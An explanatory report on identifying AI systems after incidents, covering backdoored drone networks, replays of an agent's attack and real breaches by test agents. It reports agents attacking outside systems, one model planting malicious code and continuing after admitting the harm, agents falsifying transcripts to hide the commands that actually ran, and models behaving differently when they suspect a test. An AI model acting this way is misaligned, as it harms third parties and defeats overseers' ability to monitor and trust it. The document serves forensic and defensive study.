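The overall error is the same in all three cases because the tampering affects only about 1% of the training data. The error on landing-area images reveals replacement immediately, since the drone no longer recognises the place where it should drop parcels. It doesn't reveal enhancement, because that drone still does its normal job, so an investigator who tests only normal inputs would miss the tampering.

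### Searching for the hidden trigger

To detect enhancement, the investigator has to find images that trigger the drop but shouldn't. Schneider and Breitinger assumed that the investigator has several sets of images and doesn't know which, if any, resembles the attacker's target. They used two analyses to narrow the search.

In one analysis, the investigator has the network classify a set of pictures and ranks "drop the parcel" among the 97 possible answers by how often each occurs. If 100 pictures produce 40 answers of "streetcar", 25 of "drop the parcel" and fewer of every other answer, "drop the parcel" has rank 2.

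The other analysis compares one model's activations on different sets of images, whereas CKA compares the activations of two models. A neuron counts as an active feature for a set if its average activation on that set exceeds its average on all the data by more than one standard deviation. The investigator then counts how many of a set's active features are also active for the public landing-area images.

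| Pictures resemble | Median rank of the drop | Active features | Features shared with landing-area images |
|---|---|---|---|
| The landing area | 2 | 3.90 | 1.03 |
| The attacker's target | 4 | 2.86 | 0.03 |
| Neither | 12 | 2.24 | 0 |

Rank helps to rule out unrelated pictures, but it barely separates the attacker's target from the landing area. The ranks also varied widely between networks, with standard deviations of about 7 to 23 places. Shared features identify pictures that resemble the landing area, but they do not separate the attacker's target from unrelated pictures, because both score close to zero. An investigator therefore needs both analyses. The likely target is a set that often triggers the drop but shares almost no features with a landing area.

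The unrelated pictures had a median rank of 12, although a class with no special connection to them should rank near 49, the middle of the list. Schneider and Breitinger explain that the drop class had learned from two different kinds of picture, so it covered a wider range of images and matched more unrelated ones. An investigator could easily mistake the rank of 12 for a sign that an innocent set was the target.

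The same paper reports that images associated with the attack triggered the drop about 57% of the time in enhanced networks and 1% of the time in untampered ones. It describes these as images of the related class that the investigator holds. That can't be right if the drop's median rank for that class is 4, because an answer given 57% of the time would rank first. The figures probably come from the class the attacker trained on. If so, an investigator who had the attacker's own images could easily expose the tampering, but one who had only similar images would find it difficult.

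Both analyses also worked with limited access to the network's internals. Schneider and Breitinger simulated an investigator who can read values from the drone's memory but sees three neighbouring layers jumbled together. The median ranks didn't change, and the average number of shared features was 2.14 for the landing area, 0.10 for the attacker's target and 0.03 for unrelated pictures.

### Changes in the journal version

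The 2023 journal version by Schneider and Breitinger gives only these limited-access results, and it swaps two of them. It assigns the 2.14 shared features to the attacker's target and the 0.10 to pictures like the landing area. The preprint's assignment is almost certainly correct, because the method assumes that pictures like the landing area will share features with public landing-area images. Anyone who followed the journal's table would pick the wrong set as the target.

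The journal version adds a case based on real drone footage of a football match. An innocent drone follows the referee, while a malicious one recognises a particular player's shirt number and crashes into that player. The investigator groups the network's neurons into 500 clusters and looks at the six pictures that most strongly activate a representative of each. If all six pictures for a cluster show the victim's number, the network may have learned to detect it.

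This method worked well when the innocent networks only had to tell the referee from everyone else. A few per cent of the clusters in the malicious networks' upper layers responded consistently to the victim's number, and none did in the innocent networks. When the innocent networks also had to distinguish players by number, some of their clusters responded to the victim's number too, though fewer than in the malicious networks (0.4% against 1.3% in the top layers). An investigator who examined only the suspect network would have found the victim's number whether or not it was malicious, so here the suspect must be compared with an innocent network trained for the same job.

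### What the drone experiments leave out

The investigators' task in these experiments is easier than it may be in practice. In the parcel case, they know which action caused the harm, and one of their three sets of pictures always resembles the attacker's target. A real investigator may have thousands of sets, none of which contains the target. The trigger may also depend on a combination of conditions. Schneider and Breitinger give the example of a drone that attacks only when no witnesses are in view. Such a drone would never react to photos of the victim in a crowd.

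They also tested whether an investigator can tell that a class is missing from the available data by looking for neurons that none of the pictures activate. Accuracy ranged from 13% to 100%, and a threshold that worked well for one collection could work badly for another. With the same type of network, one threshold gave 80% accuracy on ordinary photos and 33% on pictures of clothing. An investigator therefore can't be confident that the search has covered everything the network might react to.

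The networks were small and often wrong, with a 44% error rate in the parcel case. Schneider and Breitinger argue that the methods should work better on more accurate networks, which seems plausible because their reactions would be less noisy. However, an attacker could use only a few target images in training, so that the drone attacks only occasionally, or restore the original network after the attack. The averages also come from 30 networks, whereas an investigator usually has one suspect, so an average of about one shared feature is weak evidence about a single drone.

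Even a clear test result would show only what the drone tends to do. If five drones carried the same network, investigators would need flight records or physical evidence to find out which one was at the scene.

### A surgery model that suddenly fails

In other cases, investigators know which system made the harmful decisions but not why it began to make them. *On Exploring the Sub-domain of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Model Forensics* (Edwards, McCullough et al., 2022) develops the idea of "AI model ballistics" with a hypothetical case of this kind. In it, a model that has been helping doctors decide whether patients need surgery suddenly starts to give bad advice, and several patients die.

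Someone may have replaced the model, gradually corrupted it with bad training data, or built it to turn harmful later. Innocent explanations include a software update, a mistake in the code that prepares patient records, or new inputs that made the model less accurate. Edwards and colleagues suggest checking the system logs for a download of another model, finding out who last changed the model file, and comparing its hash with one stored offline. They also suggest testing whether someone manipulated the recorded inputs, and asking medical experts whether the model's apparent reasons make sense.

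If the hospital had kept a copy of the old model, investigators could use it as a control and run the same patient records through both versions. Different answers would suggest that the model had changed. If both gave the same bad answers, the fault would more likely lie in the records or in the code that prepares them.

Edwards and colleagues' case is a sensible checklist, but they didn't carry out the investigation, so it doesn't show how often these checks would find the right cause.

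### Replaying an agent's incident

The best evidence on replays of language-model agents comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a long task. In July 2026, UK AISI gave several models a cybersecurity challenge, with internet access and some safety filters turned off. Its *Incident Report* states that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. No known harm resulted. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* adds that 17 of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

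The institute had run the models itself and didn't need forensic methods to identify them, so the incident is a useful check on how well conduct alone would have identified the right model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, which leaves one such run among the other models' 79. Runs with unsanctioned actions were therefore about 17 times as common for Mythos 5, though this figure is rough because it depends on a single run by another model.

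In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. Its reasoning described the maintainer as a simulated character. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this case for the institute to find out whether that mistaken belief explained the attack.

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so agents on long tasks regularly replace their history with a summary. The researchers cut off the original transcript just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, summarized it, and let the model continue from the summary for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access responded to the model's actions, using information from the original transcripts.

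The researchers kept the task and the earlier work the same in every replay and varied only the evidence in the summary that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They made up to 16 edits to this evidence, in steps of two, and ran 25 replays at each step, or 225 per model.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays with 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. Preparing an attack counted as continuing, as did attempting one. The mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation, because the model continued even when the summary contained strong evidence against that belief.

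With more than about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when questioned, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test, but it kept attacking when it resumed the task. Questioning alone would have been misleading, so an investigator who wants to know how an agent would act should also replay the task.

The recurrence rate of 100% is consistent with the original nine runs in 43, because each replay began after Mythos 5 had already taken steps against the maintainer. The replays therefore measured how likely the model was to continue, not to start. Even replays with no other edits weren't exact copies of the incident, because they used neutral terms throughout in place of words such as "persona" and "sim", which the original summary had used for real people and systems.

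### Would another model have done the same?

Järviniemi and colleagues also gave the summary of Mythos 5's work to other models. Across ten models, including Mythos 5, 42% of the replays continued the attack. A model that had no part in an incident may therefore continue an attack that another model began. A replay that starts late in the incident is weak evidence of which model was responsible, because the transcript makes every candidate more likely to act the same way.

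A fairer comparison starts before the harmful conduct. For a broader test, the researchers generated 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts to solve it. They recorded how often each model then tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
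| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Suppose one of these models had made such an attempt in similar circumstances and the logs were missing. Mythos 5 would be about 200 times as likely as Mythos 5.1 to make such an attempt, but less than twice as likely as GPT-6 Astra. The conduct could therefore make Mythos 5.1 a very unlikely suspect and still leave both Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra as strong ones.

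The gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 also shows that an update after the incident could badly mislead an investigator, who would almost never see the behaviour in the newer version.

These rates depend on the scenarios as well as the models. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't complete an attack, their reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and the newer Anthropic models mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. GPT-5.5's rate of 0% might therefore rise if an attack were easier. Opus 4.8's rate may also be too low, because it hit its text length limit in 153 of 200 runs. An investigator should reproduce the incident's obstacles as carefully as its instructions.

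### When a model suspects a test

A replay is more useful if the model treats it as real. Järviniemi and colleagues looked for two kinds of suspicion in the models' written reasoning. If a model concludes that its surroundings are fake, it may do things it wouldn't do to real people, and the replay would exaggerate the danger. If it recognises a test of its behaviour, it may act more carefully than usual, and the replay would understate the danger.

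In 89% of the broader test's runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tools' results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and every other model in less than 10%. GPT-6 Astra's 32% attack rate therefore may not show what it would do on the real internet, although the attacks also broke the rules of the simulated task. The researchers left the model out of their main analysis of the incident for the same reason.

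Mythos 5 said in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its behaviour, but when the researchers asked it afterwards, it identified that purpose 45% of the time. Anthropic's newer models raised the possibility much more often and attacked much less. They may have become safer, or better at spotting tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right. In its analysis of separate incidents, Anthropic suggests that changes in training made biased reasoning less common in its models. That may well be true, but the institute's results can't confirm it.

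A model may behave differently when it suspects a test, so a failure to reproduce an incident is weak evidence that the model was not involved, especially if its reasoning mentions a test. A successful replay is stronger evidence when the model shows no such suspicion. But written reasoning is an imperfect guide, because a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour.

The choice of software for the replay can also introduce errors. Järviniemi and colleagues used Opus 5 to run the simulations in the broader test and to classify the models' responses, although Opus 5 was one of the models tested and came from the same company as Mythos 5. In a disputed case, it would be better to have people, or a model from an uninvolved company, check a sample of the classifications.

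A model may say it is in a simulation when it isn't. Mythos 5 made such statements while acting against a real person, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for simulation awareness in the company's internal use of its models. An investigator who finds such a statement in a log shouldn't assume that the log came from a test.

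## How have AI systems been identified in real incidents?

In the best-documented recent cases, investigators identified AI systems from credentials, server names, account activity and company records, and made little use of how the models write. The developer usually held the decisive evidence. OpenAI took nine days to recognise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026, and outsiders took about four months to trace two earlier episodes to the company.

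### What Hugging Face knew

The agents had access to parts of Hugging Face's internal systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a log of more than 17,000 events that the intruder left. Hugging Face's own AI agents analysed the log, reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials (passwords and access keys) that the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity.

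Hugging Face concluded that an autonomous agent system had run the whole intrusion from many short-lived sandboxes (isolated computers). It also thought the software around the model looked like a tool for security research. This was a good inference, because the agents were taking a cybersecurity test. But the disclosure includes little of the evidence for this inference, so readers could not have checked it at the time.

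The company did not know which model the agents used, and suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model with no restrictions. Neither was quite right, because the agents were running inside OpenAI, which had reduced their safeguards for the test. An investigator who considered only commercial services and downloadable models would have missed the model that carried out most of the agents' work.

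Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers. Investigators who expect to handle this kind of evidence should have such a model ready.

### How OpenAI made the connection

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the breach on 17 July, when it asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached any of its data. Two days later, OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory, a service that supplies software packages to its research computers. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's August technical report, staff had no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face.

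The link emerged on 20 July. The agents had been storing files in an account at another company, and OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved from it. When they contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced, the two companies found three matches:

- Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials in its response to the breach.
- The name of OpenAI's Artifactory server had come up in Hugging Face's investigation.
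- The same outside storage account had come up there too.

Any one of these could have another explanation. Some of the credentials the agents used were exposed on the internet, where a different intruder could have found them. A customer's server name may appear in a company's records for ordinary reasons, or because someone else has taken over the server. But all three together, alongside OpenAI's records of its agents' activity, are very hard to explain unless both companies were investigating the same intrusion.

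Two of the three clues were in Hugging Face's own investigation. It isn't clear when the company found the server name, or whether an outsider would have recognised it as OpenAI's.

The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model" had driven the incident. A week later it said the second model was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. The announcement did not include the evidence that connected the two investigations. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), dated 7 August, includes the exchange about credentials, and the technical report of 26 August describes all three matches.

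Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face* notes that early accounts disagreed about how quickly OpenAI recognised its own agents. It cites a Reuters report that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and contacted the FBI before OpenAI recognised the agents, which fits the timeline OpenAI later published.

### From a developer to particular models

The technical report attributes the main chain of events to the internal research model, which only a small number of OpenAI staff had been using. GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller part. For example, one of its agents copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one, and another read ten protected rows of an evaluation dataset. OpenAI also found that some of the activity against its own systems on 19 July came from a different internal model, which belonged to the same family as the forthcoming Astra but had different post-training.

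An outsider would have struggled to tell apart three recent models from the same developer, since even the best text-based methods rarely identify the exact version. OpenAI ran the tests itself, so it could presumably tell from its records which model each run used.

OpenAI could also trace suspicious activity to its own agents before the breach. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led responders to the ExploitGym test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. In July, OpenAI lacked a link between the activity on its own network and the damage on someone else's.

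OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company did not run its monitors, which read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had by then improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

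### Did behavioural fingerprinting play a part?

OpenAI did not mention comparing writing style, test answers or activations when it explained how it made the connection. Behavioural fingerprinting therefore seems not to have been used in the July identification, which relied on ordinary digital forensics.

Identification from behaviour would probably have given Hugging Face only a rough lead. The company had a log of actions instead of long passages of prose, and no service to query. Nobody outside OpenAI had reference outputs from the research model. Even GPT-5.6 Sol was running without the public version's system prompt and safeguards, so the public service's outputs would have been an imperfect reference. A frontier model might still have recognised OpenAI's general style in any notes or code the agents left, as Opus 5.5 did with texts by models released after it, and this could have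 helped Hugging Face decide which company to call first.

Outsiders have less chance of testing the research model now. OpenAI deactivated it after the incident, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access.

### What independent reviewers could check

OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. It estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 of them took part in the attack.

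This strongly supports the claim that OpenAI's agents were responsible, since the reviewers read transcripts of agents taking part. It gives weaker support for how responsibility was divided between the models. The reviewers depended on OpenAI for the transcripts, did not see its report before publication, and had no mandate to verify it or to examine how OpenAI had investigated.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, except a description of the review's scope and terms. METR states that any removals left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting decisions.

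The transcripts were not entirely reliable, because some agents had worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one that ran. METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Investigators should therefore compare an agent's transcript with records that the agent could not alter, such as the victim's server logs. There was also so much material that the reviewers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

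### The activity in May

In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found signs that OpenAI's agents had been active on Hugging Face two months before the July breach. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, reports his finding that the agents had taken over two users' accounts and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers as early as 13 May. He and other researchers thought this looked like an attempt to map or test the network. They found no evidence that this activity led to a breach, and neither they nor OpenAI found evidence that it was part of the July incident.

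Two outside experts supported the attribution to OpenAI's agents. Tom Hegel of the security company SentinelOne said the activity matched the agents' known behaviour "to a tee". Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, agreed that the agents were responsible.

This is a kind of behavioural evidence based on the agents' methods rather than on statistical patterns in a model's outputs. Security researchers have long linked intrusions by comparing methods. A match is most convincing when few other groups use the same methods, but it can't by itself show which model was running. The reported comments don't include an error rate or a comparison with other companies' agents.

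OpenAI said it had already disclosed the 13 May event. Its August report describes an agent that used one exposed Hugging Face credential that day while looking for a protein file, but the researchers said the activity they had found went further. In the report's timeline, the first confirmed case of agents writing a file to any outside platform was on 26 May. If Wiedermann-Moeller is right about the files sent on 13 May, OpenAI's review either missed them or did not count them as files written to a platform.

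### Packages that named their maker

RubyGems distributes software packages for the programming language Ruby. In May 2026, unknown accounts uploaded so many packages that RubyGems closed registration for four days. Security companies noticed the campaign at the time but could not explain why the packages were collecting public information from the websites of British local councils.

Von Arx and two other researchers, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, attributed the packages to OpenAI's agents in September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*, sets out their evidence:

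- Hundreds of package names contained "oai", and 15 packages listed "oai" as their author.
- One package gave a contact address that began with "openai".
- Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classified the samples they tested as entirely AI-generated.
- In June, the agents were trying to reach 49 of the same files as agents in an earlier incident.

The names are weak evidence because anyone can put "oai" in a package name, including someone who wants to blame OpenAI. Pangram's result suggests that an AI wrote the packages but doesn't identify which one. The overlap in files is more persuasive, since two unrelated groups are unlikely to want so many of the same obscure documents. But it links one set of agents to another, so it points to OpenAI only if the earlier attribution was correct.

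The researchers called the evidence circumstantial, and RubyGems said it could not tell who had written the packages. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents were involved and said their tasks were benign. According to two people cited by Claims Journal, OpenAI's employees did not know about the agents' involvement until the Nightingale Collective discovered it. The company held the records that could settle the question, but searched them only after outsiders prompted it to.

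In a third case, identification relied partly on what the agents called themselves. Wolf's *Wrong Gone AI AI* describes roughly 18,000 posts on a small German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Safety researchers judged that these agents were separate from the group that reached Hugging Face. Self-identification is particularly weak evidence here, because models that name the wrong developer most often name OpenAI. Thousands of consistent posts would still be a reason to ask OpenAI to check its records.

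### A developer searching its own records

Anthropic's disclosures show what a developer can establish about incidents involving its own models. By 9 September 2026, the company had disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described the environment as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

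Anthropic knew which models it had been testing, so it didn't have to identify them and could investigate why they had acted as they did. It judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and it found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. A victim could not have learned either from its own server logs.

Outsiders can't tell what such a search missed. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log misconduct by their agents systematically and investigate the most serious cases in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it.

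### Prompts, configuration files and logs

Investigators sometimes recover part of an AI system from a suspect's software or computer, as C4ADS did with the scam tools. A configuration file can identify a model far more precisely than most fingerprints can. But it shows only which model the software requested, and a reseller may have supplied a different one.

A recovered system prompt is better evidence of what the operator wanted than of which model received it, because the same prompt works with many models. Distinctive wording that appears in the prompts of two operations can link them, unless both operators bought the prompt from the same seller.

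The most useful record is usually a deployment log, which the software writes as the system runs. A good log records the time of each request, the account, the model version that answered, the full input and output, and any tools the model used. Different organisations often hold different parts of this record. The model's provider may have the account and the prompts, the company that deployed it may have the tool calls, and the victim has only what reached its own computers. Investigators can join these records by matching times, credentials or addresses, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did.

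Shared accounts make identification harder. Many of OpenAI's test runs used the same Artifactory credential, so a log entry that recorded only the credential could not be traced to a particular agent. Giving each run its own credential would have avoided this ambiguity.

### Which evidence disappears first

Digital investigators collect evidence in its "order of volatility", starting with whatever will vanish soonest. For an AI agent, the order is roughly this:

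| Evidence | How investigators lose it | What it can show | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory, including activations | The processor reuses the memory or the program stops | The model's calculations at that moment | Whoever runs the hardware |
| Context window | The session ends, or a summary replaces older text | Everything the model had in front of it when it acted | Whoever runs the agent |
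| Sandbox files | The sandbox closes | Scripts, downloads and results | Whoever runs the agent |
| Logs | Someone deletes them, or a time limit expires | Accounts, requests, model versions and actions | Provider, deployer and victim, in parts |
| Weights | The developer updates or withdraws the model | Whether the same model would do it again | The developer, or anyone if they are open |
| Training records | The developer discards them | How the behaviour may have arisen | The developer |

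An accelerator is a processor designed for AI calculations, and the context window is the text a model can take into account at one time. Which evidence lasts longest can vary. A careful company may keep full transcripts for years, while a scammer may delete the logs every night and keep the model file.

Stopping an incident can destroy evidence of it. When OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in early July, before the Hugging Face breach, it cleared the agents' first message board as a side effect. Much of the board's content may have survived, because OpenAI had taken the old system offline and preserved its storage. On 20 July, its staff shut down programs that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and began rebuilding a group of servers. Each step was a sensible way to limit the damage but could have erased useful evidence.

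OpenAI preserved the files in the outside storage account before removing them. Those files contained the Hugging Face credentials that prompted the call on 20 July, so deleting them without preserving them first might have delayed the identification.

OpenAI also had longer-lived evidence in the research model's weights and training records. It moved the weights into restricted storage, which would allow later tests on the exact model. OpenAI found in the training records that unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. This helps to explain the agents' behaviour, though OpenAI did not need it to identify them.

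Most rows of the table describe things that a victim never has. Hugging Face could examine its own servers, but the agents' context, reasoning and weights were all at OpenAI. A victim can ask for such records only once it knows whom to ask, and by then the provider may have deleted them on its normal schedule. The first request should therefore be to preserve the records, even if lawyers have not settled who may read them.

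### Models that leave no provider log

If an intruder uses a commercial model, the provider receives the requests and can ban the account, as OpenAI did with the scammers' accounts. If the intruder downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer, the developer has no account, payment or prompt to look up.

Partly for this reason, Hugging Face chose a local model, GLM-5.2, for its investigation. The model ran on the company's own computers, so the attack data and stolen credentials never left them. An attacker running a model locally would have had the same privacy.

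Any record of such a model's use is on the machine that ran it, which the operator may own or rent. The machine may hold a model file, a saved prompt, a command history or a log from the software that runs the model, but the operator can turn off logging and delete the rest. A company that rents out computers may know who paid and when the machine was running, but not what the model wrote. If investigators seize the machine, they can compare any model file on it with published models. Otherwise, they have only the outputs and the traces on the victim's side.

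### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some companies to keep logs and report incidents. Most of these duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions or critical infrastructure.

- **Article 12:** A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system.
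- **Article 19:** The provider must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law says otherwise.
- **Article 26:** The organisation using the system has the same six-month minimum for the logs it controls. If it identifies a serious incident, it must tell the provider immediately, then the authorities.
- **Article 73:** The provider must report a serious incident to the authorities once it establishes a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

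Under Article 73, the provider also may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes until it has informed the authorities. This addresses the risk that an update will change the system before an outside investigator can examine it. Article 12 is less helpful for identification because it doesn't expressly require the log to include the exact model version, the system prompt or a signed attestation of the version.

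The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI built into certain regulated products a year later. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk requirements, including Articles 12, 19 and 26, until as late as December 2027 for the first group and August 2028 for the second. Investigators need to check which dates were in force when the incident happened.

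These four articles would have done little to help Hugging Face in any case. The Act generally excludes research and testing on a model before its release, and OpenAI never put its research model on the market. A scammer running a downloaded model is unlikely to comply with a logging requirement. The duties should be most useful when a known organisation has deployed a system openly, as in the hypothetical case of the hospital's surgery model.

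## How strong is the evidence that an identification provides?

A method that recognises the right model 98% of the time can still give a match that is probably wrong. The strength of a match as evidence depends on how often the method also matches other models and how many other models could have been the source. Courts also want to know whether the method works in conditions like those of the case, but researchers have rarely tested this for AI systems.

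### From a match to a probability

Forensic scientists measure the strength of a finding by its likelihood ratio (LR):

LR = *P*(match | the suspect is the source) / *P*(match | something else is the source).

Bayes' rule shows how the finding changes the odds that the suspect is the source:

odds after the test = odds before the test × LR.

Suppose a test matches the true model 98% of the time and each wrong model 1% of the time, so a match has a likelihood ratio of 98. If there are 20 equally likely candidates, the odds that a particular one is the source are 1 to 19. A match raises them to 98 to 19, a probability of 98/117, or about 84%. If there are 200 candidates, a match raises the odds from 1 to 199 to 98 to 199, a probability of about 33%. The test is equally accurate in both cases, but searching 200 models should produce about two false matches along with the true one.

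Those figures apply to a match when the investigator has tested only one candidate. If the investigator tests all 20 and only one matches, the probability that the match is correct rises to 99.6%, because the test has also given evidence against the other 19. With 200 candidates, a lone match would be correct about 96% of the time, but 86% of searches would produce two or more matches. These calculations assume that the test's errors on different candidates are independent, which is unlikely for models from the same family.

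Candidates are also rarely equally likely to begin with. If payment records had already made one model 50% likely, the same match would raise its probability to 99%.

The likelihood ratio differs from the odds that the suspect is the source, which also depend on how many candidates there are. With 200 candidates, the suspect is probably not the source even if the match is 98 times as probable with the suspect as the source as with another candidate as the source. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for England and Wales, calls confusing the two the transposed conditional, or prosecutor's fallacy, and recommends that experts include a standard warning about it in their reports. The expert's job is to say how much more probable the findings are under one account than another, and the court then weighs that with the rest of the evidence.

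### If the source is not on the list

If the true source is not among the candidates, every match is wrong. If a test has a 1% chance of falsely matching each model, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false match is 18% for a list of 20 models and 87% for a list of 200.

Usually the investigator doesn't know whether the source is on the list. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it is one of 20 listed models and a 50% chance that it is something else, such as a private fine-tune. If the investigator tests all 20 and only one matches, the probability that this model is the source is about 83%, compared with 99.6% if the source were known to be on the list. Nearly all of the remaining 17% is the probability that the source is unlisted.

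Even 83% is too high if the unlisted source resembles a listed one. Fable 5.2 and two other frontier models attributed at least 89% of Kimi K3's texts to Claude. Even if they recognised every text that Claude wrote, they would be only about 1.1 times as likely to answer "Claude" for a text by Claude as for one by Kimi K3. The same answer is much stronger evidence against a Gemini model, because they almost never mistook Gemini's texts for another lab's.

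A likelihood ratio therefore means little until the investigator has stated the alternative. If nobody can formulate one, the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes' *Guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) requires the expert to say that they are not reporting on the value of the findings. The guideline also warns against choosing an alternative because it gives a large ratio. When the real dispute is between a model and its imitator, "some unrelated model wrote it" would often be such a choice.

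### Turning scores into ratios

Most identification methods produce a similarity score, which is neither a probability nor a likelihood ratio. To convert the score to a likelihood ratio, the investigator needs scores from many pairs of models known to be related or unrelated. If 30 of 100 related pairs and 10 of 100 unrelated pairs score between 0.80 and 0.85, a score in that range has a likelihood ratio of 3.

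The strength of the evidence depends heavily on the choice of reference pairs. Two models with a REEF score of 0.72 would look related by the REEF developers' figures, but that was the average score for unrelated models in Tang and colleagues' later test.

A method is well calibrated if its ratios mean what they appear to mean. For example, it should report a ratio of 10 ten times as often for true sources as for wrong ones. One measure of this is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, which van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues, in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, review for automated systems. It is

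½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) for true sources + average of log₂(1 + LR) for wrong ones].

A perfect method scores 0, and one that always gives an uninformative ratio of 1 scores 1. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply, because a ratio of 98 adds only 0.015 to the first average's total when the source is true but adds 6.6 to the second's when it is wrong. The AUC, which researchers usually report for methods such as REEF, depends only on how the scores are ranked, so it would stay the same if every ratio were ten times too high.

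Small tests can also make evidence look stronger than it is. Fang and colleagues' test for substituted models caught every substitution and raised no false alarms in 16 trials. Dividing 100% by 0% would give an alarm an infinite likelihood ratio. But a method with a true false alarm rate of 17% would still raise none in 16 trials about 5% of the time, so the real ratio could be as low as 6. *What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?* argues that experts should estimate the ratio from data and report how precise the estimate is, which would prevent this overstatement.

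### Tests that resemble the case

An error rate applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. LLMmap's accuracy, for example, fell from 95% to as low as 37% when other researchers tested it on newer models with long system prompts. An expert who quoted the 95% figure for a heavily customised chatbot would badly mislead a court.

The error rate of an AI-text detector can depend greatly on the kind of text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors that judge whether any AI wrote a text, not which one. They used 1,992 human passages and matching passages from each of four AI models. On Amazon reviews averaging about 80 words, the false positive rate was 0.5% for Pangram, 2.4% for GPTZero and 31% for an older open-source detector based on RoBERTa. On news articles, the RoBERTa detector's rate rose to 78%, while the rates for the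 other two were 1% or less.

Based on these figures, a positive result for a review has a ratio of about 200 with Pangram and about 40 with GPTZero. If 1 in 100 reviews came from an AI, a positive result would be right about 67% of the time with Pangram and 29% with GPTZero.

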